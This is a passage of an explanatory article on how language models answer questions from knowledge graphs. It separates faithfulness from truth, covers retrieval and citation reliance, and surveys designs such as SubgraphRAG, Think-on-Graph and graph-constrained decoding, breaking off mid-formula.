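# Faithfulness and Truth in Answers Drawn from Knowledge Graphs

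## How does a language model answer from part of a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph stores facts about entities such as people, places, companies and currencies. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a named relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, and Amazon, Microsoft and many other companies followed with their own. More recently, developers have connected such graphs to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The combined system looks up facts relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. Roughly speaking, the answer is faithful if it follows from those facts and adds nothing to them. A faithful answer may still be false, since the graph may be wrong.

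### Entities, relations and hops

Researchers still disagree about exactly what "knowledge graph" means. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, define it broadly as a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes are entities and whose edges are relations between them. The graph can be written as a set of triples, *G* = {(*s*, *r*, *o*)}, where *s* is the subject, *r* the relation and *o* the object. In a drawing of the graph, each entity is a dot and each triple is a labeled arrow.

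People who build a knowledge graph record incomplete information by leaving an arrow out. Hogan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary graph for a Chilean tourist board, which has no start date for a food-truck festival. The festival presumably has a start date, but a program that searches the graph finds only that the arrow is missing.

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for systems that answer questions from knowledge graphs, includes the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" No single triple answers it. A search has to go from Paris to France and then from France to the euro, and each of these steps along one arrow is a hop. The support path is the chain of triples that leads from the entity in the question to the answer. Here it is (Paris, capital of, France) followed by (France, currency, euro). Researchers call this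 a multi-hop question, whereas a single-hop question can be answered from one triple.

### From the question to the answer

The source graph is the whole graph from which a system draws its facts. The system first finds the question's starting point in this graph, a step called entity linking. For the currency question, a program matches the word "Paris" to an entry. The name alone isn't enough, because "Paris" could be the French capital, a city in Texas or the Trojan prince. Wikidata, the large public graph that the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, has two entries named "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album, and only their identifiers and descriptions tell them apart. If the program chooses the wrong entry, every later step works from that mistake.

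Next, the system collects the triples around that entry as candidates. In the simple method from *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023), these are the triples that include the entity in the question. Baek and colleagues counted more than 1,000 of them for 27% of the questions in WebQSP, a standard set of test questions. Most candidates are irrelevant to the user's question.

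The triples that touch Paris are not enough to answer the currency question, because the triple about the euro starts at France. The search must go out two hops, and the number of candidates grows with each hop. If the graph holds only (France, capital, Paris), a search from Paris must also follow that arrow backwards. To allow this, the system in *Reasoning by Exploration* (2025) adds a reverse arrow for every arrow in the graph.

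The system then selects from the candidate triples. The same paper points out that a large graph does not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Even the candidates may be too many, and irrelevant ones can mislead the model, so Baek and colleagues rank them. A second, smaller model turns the question and each triple into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system keeps the triples whose numbers are closest to the question's. These triples form the retrieved subgraph. In *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024), the subgraph usually consists of 100 triples, on average about 2.3% of the candidates.

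Selection by similarity works less well on questions with more than one hop. The word "France" isn't in the currency question, so a triple about France may look less relevant than one about Paris. The language model receives only the selected triples, and any answer missing from them is unavailable to it. Li and colleagues measured how often the 100 selected triples contained the right answer. On WebQSP, selection by similarity alone found 94% of the answers to one-hop questions but only 25% of the answers to two-hop questions. Their own method, which also considers how far each triple is from the entity in the question, found 98% and 88%.

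A language model works on text, so the system must now write the triples out. Researchers have tried elaborate ways of turning them into sentences, but Baek and colleagues found that it works well simply to print subject, relation and object in brackets. For the currency question, the result might look like this:

```
(Paris, capital of, France)
(France, currency, euro)
(France, former currency, French franc)
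(France, part of, Europe)
```

The first two lines are the support path. The other two are typical of what a retriever returns with it, and the third line is a plausible wrong answer.

The system places this list in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Baek and colleagues put a line above the list describing the facts as "meaningful to answer the question", and put the question below. Li and colleagues more explicitly instruct the model to answer from the triples, and they include a worked example about a baseball mascot, Lou Seal. The example goes from the mascot to its team, the San Francisco Giants, and then to the years the team won the World Series. The model imitates this pattern. For the currency question, it would write that Paris is the capital of France, that the currency of France is the euro, and that the answer is therefore "euro".

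The sequence above is the common design, though some systems instead have the model translate the question into a formal query, which a database then runs against the graph. Without the graph, the model produces an answer *y* to a question *x* with probability P(*y* | *x*). With the written-out triples *k* in front of the question, the probability becomes P(*y* | *k*, *x*). Adding the triples changes only the input. The model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, stay the same, and so does its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can answer from those weights with no facts supplied. The instruction to use the triples is just more text in the prompt, and nothing in the procedure prevents the model from using its parametric knowledge.

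### Curated graphs and extracted graphs

Source graphs are built in two ways. In the first, people write the facts or import them from existing databases. Wikidata is the best-known example. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*, it holds over 120 million items, and more than 24,000 volunteers verify, update and expand it. Bots have copied a large share of its content from other databases. A statement can include a reference to its source and a date for which it holds. In autumn 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland opened a version of the data for generative AI developers, and it received 100,000 to 150,000 accesses a month.

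DBpedia, another public graph, consists of triples that software extracts from Wikipedia. Freebase was a community-built graph that Google decided in 2014 to close in favour of Wikidata. Researchers still use it because two question sets, WebQSP and the harder CWQ, are based on it.

The second way is to have a language model read documents and write the triples itself. This appeals to anyone whose knowledge is in reports, manuals or articles. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes the usual steps. The model extracts entities and relations from the text, and the system then merges different mentions of the same entity to avoid near-duplicates in the graph. The merging is imperfect, and the name in a user's question may have no exact match in the graph, which undermines entity linking before retrieval begins.

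Extraction can also change a fact. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which an extractor can turn into the triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). The triple states the opposite of the sentence, so a model that answers from it is faithful to the graph but contradicts the source document.

*GraphMERT* (2025) describes a subtler fault in its medical graphs. The extracting model replaced a medical vocabulary's precise definitions of relations with its own looser understanding, even when the prompt contained several examples of correct use. So parametric knowledge can enter when a model writes the graph as well as when a model writes the answer.

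*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were anomalous. Most of these were only loosely related to the evidence. In 0.65% of all triples the fact had no basis in the source, and in 0.27% the meaning or direction had changed. The rate is low for a single triple, but if anomalies occurred independently, nearly 5% of two-triple paths would contain at least one. The check covered only triples the model wrote, so it doesn't measure how many facts in the documents the model failed to extract.

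*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) shows that second kind of loss. It used a language model to turn 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles on Latin American culture into graphs, then tested a small model on multiple-choice questions about the articles. The small model answered 60.2% correctly with no help, 89.7% with the best system that used the extracted graphs, and 93.4% with passages from the original articles.

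Poulenard and colleagues blame the gap on extraction, with decent evidence. When they gave the extractor hints about the questions' topics, the graph's score rose to 91.4%. They also think the gap understates the loss, since a model can often find the right option by ruling out the others. On questions about food, however, the graph did better than the text, 93.0% against 87.4%.

*TRIAGE* (2026), which proposes monitoring graph systems stage by stage, states that current systems give no sign of a failed extraction until they produce a wrong answer.

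### Why people expect graphs to help

Graphs can help with several defects of a language model's memory. Baek and colleagues list these: what a model has learned may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, changing it through further training is expensive, and it is hard to tell which piece of knowledge the model used for a given answer. A triple, by contrast, is explicit, so a person can read it and dispute it. A program can query many triples together, for example to list every country in the graph whose currency is the euro. Triples are also easy to correct. When Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro in January 2023, an editor could update a graph with a small edit, while models trained before then still had the kuna in their weights. The system can also show the user the two triples it used to answer.

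Triples are also short. In Poulenard and colleagues' comparison, the graph system needed an average of 875 tokens (word fragments) of input per question, while the text system needed 2,814.

Another hope is that a graph will help the search follow connections between facts. Ordinary retrieval looks for passages that resemble the question. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, explain that a graph lets the search continue from there to related facts that may not resemble the question, such as the triple about France.

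Graph retrieval has had mixed results so far. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which it was 13.4% less accurate than plain text retrieval on Natural Questions, a general question set, and lost 16.6% on questions that depend on current information. On multi-hop questions it gained 4.5%, with 2.3 times the delay. Such systems typically build their graphs from documents, so we can learn little from these figures about a curated graph like Wikidata, but they suggest that putting facts into graph form does not guarantee better answers.

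Whether a user can inspect the evidence also depends on the system's design. Poulenard and colleagues' best graph system gave the model both the written triples and a learned numerical summary of the subgraph. It scored 89.7%, against 73.1% with the written triples alone. More than half of the improvement over the unaided model therefore came with the numerical summary, which users cannot read.

### Graph or memory

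Suppose the system answers "euro" and the retrieved subgraph contains both triples of the support path. As Pham and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model read the answer off the graph. The model very likely associated France with the euro already and would have given the same answer without the triples. Citing the triples in its explanation adds little evidence, because a model that already has the answer can still recite a path that leads to it.

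A language model may be able to answer a large share of test questions without the graph. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on WebQSP without any triples, and its response contained at least one correct answer for 71.0% of the questions. With their retrieved subgraphs, the figure was 90.1%. The graph clearly contributed something, but a reader who saw only the 90.1% could not tell which of those answers needed it.

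In another run, they gave the model randomly chosen triples, after removing every triple that contained a correct answer. The irrelevant triples lowered its accuracy from 71.0% with no triples to 49.6%. The model therefore still answered about half the questions correctly, even though it had been told to answer from triples that did not contain the answers. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these correct answers from ones drawn from the graph.

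Researchers have to change the graph and see how the model answers to separate the two sources. Pham and colleagues do this with the Paris question in two ways. In one version, they remove a link in the support path, so the remaining facts no longer determine the answer and the model should respond that the information is insufficient. In the other, they replace the euro with the French franc, and a model that relies on the supplied facts should answer "French franc", even though this is false of present-day France. If the model answers "euro" in either case, the answer did not come from the triples.

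## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful, and what follows about truth?

The answer "French franc", drawn from Pham and colleagues' altered graph, is faithful but false. It can be both because faithfulness is a relation between the answer and the retrieved subgraph, while truth is a relation between the answer and the world.

### Support

An answer is faithful if the retrieved subgraph entails everything in it, meaning that the answer could not be false if all the subgraph's triples were true. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to systems that retrieve text. Its method splits a long answer into claims that each contain one fact. A claim is faithful if the retrieved passages entail it, and factual if reliable sources support it, whatever the passages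 contain.

A short answer has to be read together with its question to form a complete claim, such as "the currency of the country whose capital is Paris is the French franc" for the answer "French franc". If answers were read alone, any entity in the subgraph would look like a supported answer, including a former currency.

It can be hard to tell whether a claim is entailed. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, the passage states that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model's claim is that this period is the best time to harvest them. Their automatic scorer gave the claim 0.61 out of 1. Two people who labeled the same 100 claims agreed about faithfulness on 78 and about truth on 87, but the two levels of agreement are about equal after correcting for chance.

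Triples leave less room for interpretation than prose, but they still leave some. For example, Wikidata places Sungkyunkwan University in Suwon under the relation "location" and in Seoul under a different relation. A model asked where the university is could give either answer with support from the graph.

Accuracy is a third comparison, between the answer and a benchmark's answer key. The key can contain mistakes or go out of date, so an answer can be accurate but false. For example, a key from 2020 would mark "kuna" as the correct currency of Croatia, which has used the euro since 2023.

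### Reliance

A model can give an answer that its triples entail without using them, as it might with "euro" in the currency question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then citing a passage that happens to agree.

They therefore set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally influenced the statement. Reliance requires only the last of these. A model relies on the retrieved subgraph if it gave its answer because of the subgraph's triples, so that changing the relevant ones would change the answer.

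The same distinction appears under other names. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to produce it. Corroboration doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement, so a reader can check it from the text. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a model misreading a fact in its prompt and writing something inaccurate, in which case the fact caused the statement but doesn't support it.

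Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that adding a few words to a passage can move a citation to it. They gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

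This trick moved the citation for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on the three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Without the planted words the model would repeat its first answer, so the words account for the whole effect. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% with a much larger model, but the two studies differed in how cases were chosen and scored, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

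The experiment shows that a model can cite a passage because it contains matching words. It doesn't show where "Heath Ledger" came from. The planted words also bring the cartoon passage close to really supporting the answer, so some of the moved citations may be more reasonable than they look.

Whether a model relies on the graph matters most when the graph changes. Suppose a model answers "euro" for Croatia's currency from memory, and the graph contains the same answer. If Croatia adopted another currency and an editor updated the triple, the model might still answer "euro", and the user could not have predicted this from the earlier answers because they matched the graph.

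### "Faithful", "grounded" and "factual"

Authors use these words in incompatible ways, so two papers that report high "faithfulness" may have measured different things.

"Factual" is the word most likely to mislead, because it sounds like "true". According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some researchers check factuality against world knowledge, while others check it against the source the model received, which makes it the same as faithfulness. *Listen to the Context* (2025) defines factuality by world knowledge but assumes that its knowledge base contains the relevant part of that knowledge. Under this assumption, a claim that repeats an error in the knowledge base would count as factual.

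*A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) includes a theorem that faithful responses are necessarily factual. The theorem can hold only if the retrieved knowledge is true, and a user of a knowledge graph can't assume that it is.

"Faithful" sometimes means that the model relied on the retrieved information to produce its answer. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether each correct answer came from the retrieved information. The average score is at least 0.9 on both of its question sets. (The paper calls this a "hallucination score", although a higher value is better.) But a judge that reads an answer next to some triples can see only whether they match, so the score is decent evidence that the triples support the answers but weak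 evidence that the model relied on them.

"Grounded" has at least two meanings. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) scores how the system reached its answer. An answer gets 1 if steps executed on the graph produced it, 0.5 if the model used its own knowledge to finish from partial results, and 0 if it came from the model's memory alone. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of search in graphs, defines an algorithm as grounded if it outputs only connections that it has retrieved or that were in its prior knowledge. Prior knowledge there stands for what a model learned in training, so an answer from memory alone can be fully grounded by this definition and still score 0 on the first paper's scale.

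### From the answer to the world

Four links connect a faithful answer to the world:

- **Matching:** the system has matched the question to the right entities and relations.
- **Stored facts:** the facts needed for the answer are true and current.
- **Copying:** the retrieved subgraph reproduces those facts correctly from the source graph.
- **Inference:** the answer follows from the retrieved subgraph. This link is faithfulness.

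If all four hold, the answer is true. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) imagine an ideal graph *W* that contains every true triple about some subject, and call a real graph correct if all its triples are in *W*. Let *P* be the triples that the answer *a* depends on. If the system copied them correctly and the stored facts are true, then *P* ⊆ *W*, so everything in *P* is true. If *P* also entails *a*, then *a* can't be false while *P* is true, so *a* is true. Correct matching ensures that *a* answers the question the user asked.

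Only the triples in *P* have to be true to guarantee a true answer, so the rest of the graph can contain millions of errors. But a single false triple in *P* removes the guarantee.

Matching fails if someone asks for the population of Paris and the system answers "about 24,000", which is true of Paris, Texas. A system can also match the wrong relation. If it translates "Who composed 'My Heart Will Go On'?" into a query for the song's performer, the database correctly returns Céline Dion for that query, but the composer was James Horner.

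*Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* (2020) gives a real example of a false stored fact, (Fred Goodwin, CEO of, Scotland), which arose when an extraction program shortened "Royal Bank of Scotland" to "Scotland". A model that receives this triple and reports that Goodwin was chief executive of Scotland is perfectly faithful. Stored facts also go out of date. If nobody has edited Croatia's entry since 2022, the graph still contains (Croatia, currency, kuna), which is no longer true.

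Suppose instead that an editor added the euro and kept the kuna with an end date, so the graph is now correct. A system that prints only subject, relation and object drops the date, and the model receives both currencies as if both were current. The answer "kuna" then follows from the text the model received, but not from the graph.

A copy can also omit evidence that the answer depended on. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) checked 21 findings from a financial graph system against the evidence delivered with each. In two cases, the evidence left out volume figures that the finding depended on. Such a finding can be true in the source graph even if the evidence the reader receives doesn't support it.

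Inference fails when the model has the right triples and misuses them. For example, given (France, currency, euro) and (France, former currency, French franc), it answers "French franc" when asked for France's current currency.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument with absurd premises: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A faithful answer is like the conclusion of a valid argument whose premises are the triples, and that argument is sound only if the triples are true.

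The comparison also covers answers that are unfaithful but true. In the encyclopedia's example, all popes reside at the Vatican and John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The conclusion was true when he was pope, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because other people live there too.

The analogy has limits. Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, whereas a model's use of the triple depends on what "capital of" means. The encyclopedia mentions a related dispute over "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married", which some logicians accept only with an unstated premise about bachelors. Models often add small premises like this, and there is no agreed limit on how much an answer can add and still count as faithful. Logic also has no counterpart to matching, because a sound argument need not address the question that was asked.

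### Faithful or not, true or not

An answer can be faithful, true, both or neither. In this table the question is always which currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris, and every subgraph also contains (Paris, capital of, France).

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The subgraph contains (France, currency, euro). The model answers "euro". | The subgraph contains (France, currency, French franc). The model answers "French franc". |
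| **Unfaithful** | The subgraph contains (France, part of, Europe) and no currency. The model answers "euro" from memory. | The subgraph contains (France, currency, euro). The model answers "French franc". |

Answers that are true but unfaithful can be very common. When Fadeeva and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 76 questions at length, 91.0% of its claims were true and only 37.3% were faithful, so more than half of all the claims must have been true but unfaithful. But they had prompted the model to take half its claims from the passages and half from its own knowledge, so this isn't a natural rate.

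In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models the subgraph of an unrelated question and allowed them to use their own knowledge as well. He scored their answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with the answer key. The models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The correct answers came from the models' memory rather than the graph.

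Researchers disagree about whether to count true but unsupported answers as errors. Many test sets label any unsupported claim a hallucination, but Fadeeva and colleagues object that a true statement should not count as one. Their view seems right for a user who only wants the correct answer. However, such an answer is less useful to someone who has to check it against the triples, because the triples don't show whether it is true.

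Fadeeva and colleagues also give a formula that relates the two properties:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

Making a system more faithful makes it more truthful only if its faithful answers are true more often than its unfaithful ones. Suppose 95% of faithful answers and 70% of unfaithful ones are true. Increasing the proportion of faithful answers from half to all then raises the share of true answers from 82.5% to 95%. If the graph is so outdated that only 50% of faithful answers are true, the same change lowers that share from 60% to 50%.

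In one of their experiments, they rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as altered dates and places. Support from the passages was then a weak indicator of whether a claim was true. For supported claims, the best indicator of truth they tried was the probability that the model assigned to the claim without seeing any passages.

### The arithmetic of a path

A longer path has more triples that can be false. If each triple is true with probability *r*, independently of the others, then all the triples on a path of *c* hops are true with probability *r*^*c*. Blum and colleagues use the same expression for the chance that a path suggested by a model's prior knowledge is correct. With *r* = 0.95 and three hops:

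0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

If one triple in twenty is wrong and errors are independent, about one three-hop path in seven would contain an error. The probability that every triple on a five-hop path is correct would be about 0.77.

The figure of 0.86 covers only the stored facts, so it is not the probability that the answer is true. Even when those facts are correct, the system may match the wrong entity, drop a date or misread the triples. A path with an error can also end at a true answer. From the false triple (Paris, capital of, Belgium) and the true triple (Belgium, currency, euro), a model would correctly conclude that the currency used in Paris is the euro. Suppose the other three links all hold 90% of the time, the answer is false whenever one of them fails on a correct path, and paths with an error still lead to a true answer 20% of the time. The probability of a true answer is then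 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.2, or about 0.80. The 90% and 20% are invented and would have to be measured for a real system.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since errors in a graph often share a cause. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* describes a graph that treated "two million people" as a person and recorded this person as shorter than Washington. Automatic rules can derive other errors from such a mistake, and the graph also contained the triple (Washington, is taller than, two million people). *KGEval* (2016), a method for estimating graph accuracy, uses such connections between triples because random samples that ignore them give poor estimates.

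A faulty extraction program can also make the same mistake on many web pages. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015) counted how many combinations of program and web page had produced each triple. Even triples produced by 1,000 combinations were only 75% accurate. Agreement between programs was more informative. Among triples with the same count, those found by at least eight programs were on average 70% more accurate than those found by only one.

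Dependence between errors has a limited effect on the result for a path. If each of three triples is true with probability 0.95, the probability that all three are true is between 0.85, when no two errors occur together, and 0.95, when the errors always occur together. If the errors are independent, the probability is about 0.86, near the bottom of that range.

The bigger problem is that errors cluster. A graph that is 95% correct overall may be much less accurate for one relation or region, and the average then overstates the accuracy for a user whose questions all fall there. Clustering also weakens cross-checks, because a second path to the same answer adds little evidence if the same faulty program produced both.

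### Questions that need every fact

For some questions, an answer drawn from true triples can still be false. Razniewski and colleagues use a small example graph that lists Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics but not her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If a model counts the triples to work out how many Nobel Prizes she won, it answers "one", but she won two.

The earlier guarantee doesn't cover the answer "exactly one" because the triples don't entail it. They entail that Curie won at least one Nobel Prize, and no further fact can change that. "Exactly one" follows only if we also assume the list is complete, and a new triple recording another prize would contradict it.

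Answering "none" or "the largest" requires assuming that the graph contains all the relevant facts. If a graph has no triple for Harvard's physics department, that is no good reason to answer that Harvard has none, since perhaps nobody recorded it. A search for the astronomer who discovered the most planets may return the wrong person if Geoffrey Marcy is missing from the graph.

Razniewski and colleagues define completeness for one request at a time. A graph is complete for "all awards won by Marie Curie" if that request returns the same triples from the real graph as from the ideal one. This requires much less than completeness of the whole graph, which no general-purpose graph could achieve. Database researchers have long treated completeness as a requirement separate from correctness. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) discusses Amihai Motro's notion of integrity, which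 requires a query's answer to be both correct and complete.

For a count, the retrieved subgraph must also be complete. Nasir and colleagues checked which healthcare providers in England met a 92% threshold for waiting times in August 2026. They found that 91 met it and 441 did not. One more listed provider had no available figure, so the number that met the threshold could be 91 or 92. If a retriever passed on only 100 of these records, the model could not establish either number, even if the source graph contained them all.

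## How do systems tie the answer to the graph, and how far does each guarantee reach?

Developers have mostly tried to secure faithfulness by limiting what the model can write. The loosest designs put triples in the prompt with an instruction to use them. In the strictest, the model only writes a query, and a database computes the answer. A guarantee here is a property that the system's design ensures for every question, however the model behaves. Most of these designs date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers tested them with models that are now old, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the guarantees still apply.

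### Triples in the prompt

In SubgraphRAG, a system by Li and colleagues, a small neural network scores every candidate triple. It takes as input numbers that represent the meaning of the question and of the triple's subject, relation and object, and a code for the triple's distance from the entity in the question.

To compute this code, the system gives the question's entity a mark of 1 and every other entity a mark of 0. In each round, every entity takes the average mark of the entities whose arrows point to it. If the graph held only the two triples of the currency question, the mark would move along the support path like this:

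| Round | Paris | France | euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a real graph many countries point to the euro, so its mark would be a small fraction, but still above zero. A second set of marks moves against the arrows. The network can learn from these marks that a triple about France may matter to a question about Paris.

Li and colleagues had no record of which triples each training question needed, so they trained the network on the shortest paths between the question's entity and the known answer. Such a path can reach the right answer through an irrelevant triple. If someone was born and died in London, the place-of-death triple gives as short a path to their birthplace as the place-of-birth triple. A high score therefore shows that a triple resembles those that led to answers in training, but not that this answer needs it.

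Because the network scores each triple separately, the 100 it selects are not guaranteed to include a complete support path. For CWQ questions of three or more hops, the selected triples contained on average 74% of the answers and 63% of the triples on the shortest paths.

SubgraphRAG guarantees only that the triples in the prompt come from the source graph, since a program copies them. The language model then writes the answer freely. It gives every possible next word some probability, so the triples can make an unsupported answer very unlikely but can't rule it out.

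In practice, the instruction to use the triples kept most answers inside the subgraph. Li and colleagues took the CWQ questions whose answers were in the graph and checked whether each model answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved triples. Only 1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers and 7% of its wrong ones were missing from the triples.

However, an answer can appear in the triples without following from them. GPT-4o-mini gave 2,194 wrong answers in this test, and 2,035 of them appeared in the retrieved triples.

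### Relation paths matched to the graph

In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) had the model first write a search plan called a relation path, a list of relations without entities. For the currency question, it would be "capital of", then "currency". A program starts at Paris, follows these relations and returns every matching chain of triples. The model then reads the chains and writes the answer.

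Luo and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to do both jobs, again with shortest paths as examples of good plans. The model wrote three plans for each question. The researchers built the plans from relations alone because relations change less often than entities. If France adopted a new currency, the same plan would lead to it once an editor updated the graph.

They write the whole procedure as one formula, in which *q* is the question, *a* the answer, *G* the graph and *z* a plan:

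P(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ P(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) × P(*z* | *q*), summed over all plans *z*

The last factor, the probability of the plan, doesn't contain *G*. The model writes the plan from its trained weights and the question, without using the graph. It can propose a relation that the graph lacks, in which case the program finds no match, or a relation that exists but doesn't fit the question. The other factor is the probability that the model writes *a* after reading the chains, and the model is as unconstrained in this step as it is in SubgraphRAG.

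Every chain the program returns is guaranteed to exist in the graph, but many are irrelevant. When Luo and colleagues took the endpoint of every returned chain as an answer, only 19% of these answers were correct on average on CWQ. Letting the model choose among the chains raised this to 58%, but the share of all correct answers that it found fell from 68% to 58%. Much of the system's precision therefore came from a step that carries no guarantee.

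Irrelevant paths can also make answers worse. Luo and colleagues gave the model randomly chosen paths from the graph and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both wrong and missed answers. On WebQSP, the model scored 35.2 with random paths and 49.7 with none. On CWQ, it scored slightly higher with random paths (37.6) than with none (33.8).

One of their examples shows how memory can enter at the last step. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The program returned two chains that both go from the 1946 World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then follow the same relation to a stadium. One ends at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, where the team holds spring training. The model chose Busch Stadium, which is correct.

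Luo and colleagues present this as faithful reasoning. But the two chains differ only in their last entity, so they don't show that Busch Stadium is the home stadium. The model very likely identified it using information from outside the chains.

Li and colleagues later checked this system for answers missing from the retrieved triples. On CWQ, 10% of its correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones were not in the triples, far more than with SubgraphRAG. They suspect that training is a partial cause, because over 60% of CWQ's test questions have answers that also appear in its training set. Training a model to read a graph can add to the parametric knowledge it may use instead of the graph.

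### Exploring one hop at a time

In *Reasoning on Graphs* the model commits to a plan before seeing any triples. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, instead let the model look at the graph after every hop and decide where to go next. Each round has five steps:

1. A program lists all relations attached to the current entities.
2. The model keeps the three that look most useful.
3. The program looks up the entities at the other end of those relations.
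4. The model keeps the three best paths.
5. The model judges whether these paths are enough to answer the question.

If they are, the model writes the answer; otherwise another round begins, up to three. With these settings, a single question can take 22 calls to the model.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the majority party in the country whose capital is Canberra. In the first round, the model keeps the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The graph has no relation for the majority party, but the model finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) and adds Albanese's party from memory.

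The answer is correct, and Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that stop when a relation is missing. But the answer is unfaithful by the definition used here, because the triples don't include Albanese's party or establish that a prime minister's party has the majority.

The guarantee covers the explored triples, which a program read from the graph, but not the model's choices between them. If the model drops the right entity in the first round, later rounds may be unable to reach it again. If the paths are still insufficient after the last round, the system discards them and asks the model to answer from memory alone.

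Sun and colleagues examined the correct answers on three question sets. Roughly 20% rested on the model's memory alone, and about another 7% combined memory with explored paths, so more than a quarter lacked full support from the graph. The analysis left out wrong answers, so it doesn't show how reliable the model was when it fell back on memory.

Sun and colleagues also compared the explored paths with the reference query for each question. For an average of 21% of the correct answers, the paths and the query had no relations in common. The researchers conclude that the system had found new routes to the answer. Some of these answers may instead have come from memory, since the share of answers from memory is about the same.

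The paths are still useful when an answer is wrong. When asked for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, the system gave an outdated name, Bright House Field. A user could follow the path back to the triple with the old name and correct it.

### Masking words that leave the graph

An unconstrained model can write a path that doesn't exist in the graph. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by constraining the model as it writes.

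Their system first collects every path of up to two hops from the question's entity and writes each one out as text. It stores these texts in a prefix tree, a structure in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. Take Pham and colleagues' altered graph, in which France's currency is the French franc, and suppose it also contains a triple for the river in Paris. The tree would look like this:

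```
Paris
├── capital of ── France
│                 ├── currency ── French franc
│                 └── part of ─── Europe
└── located on ── Seine
```

A language model writes in tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks from these. The prefix tree adds a mask, which sets the probability to zero for any token that would take the text off the tree. Real names usually consist of several tokens, but here each name counts as one, and the probabilities are invented:

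| Text so far | Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, capital of, France | currency | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | president | 0.35 | 0 |
| | part of | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Paris, capital of, France, currency | euro | 0.97 | 0 |
| | French franc | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | US dollar | 0.01 | 0 |

The model assigns a high probability to "euro", but no stored path continues with that word. "French franc" is the only option left, so the system writes it despite its low probability.

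In symbols, the probability of a path with tokens *w*₁, *w*₂, … is the product over all steps *i* of

P(*wᵢ* | *q*, *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁) × C(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)

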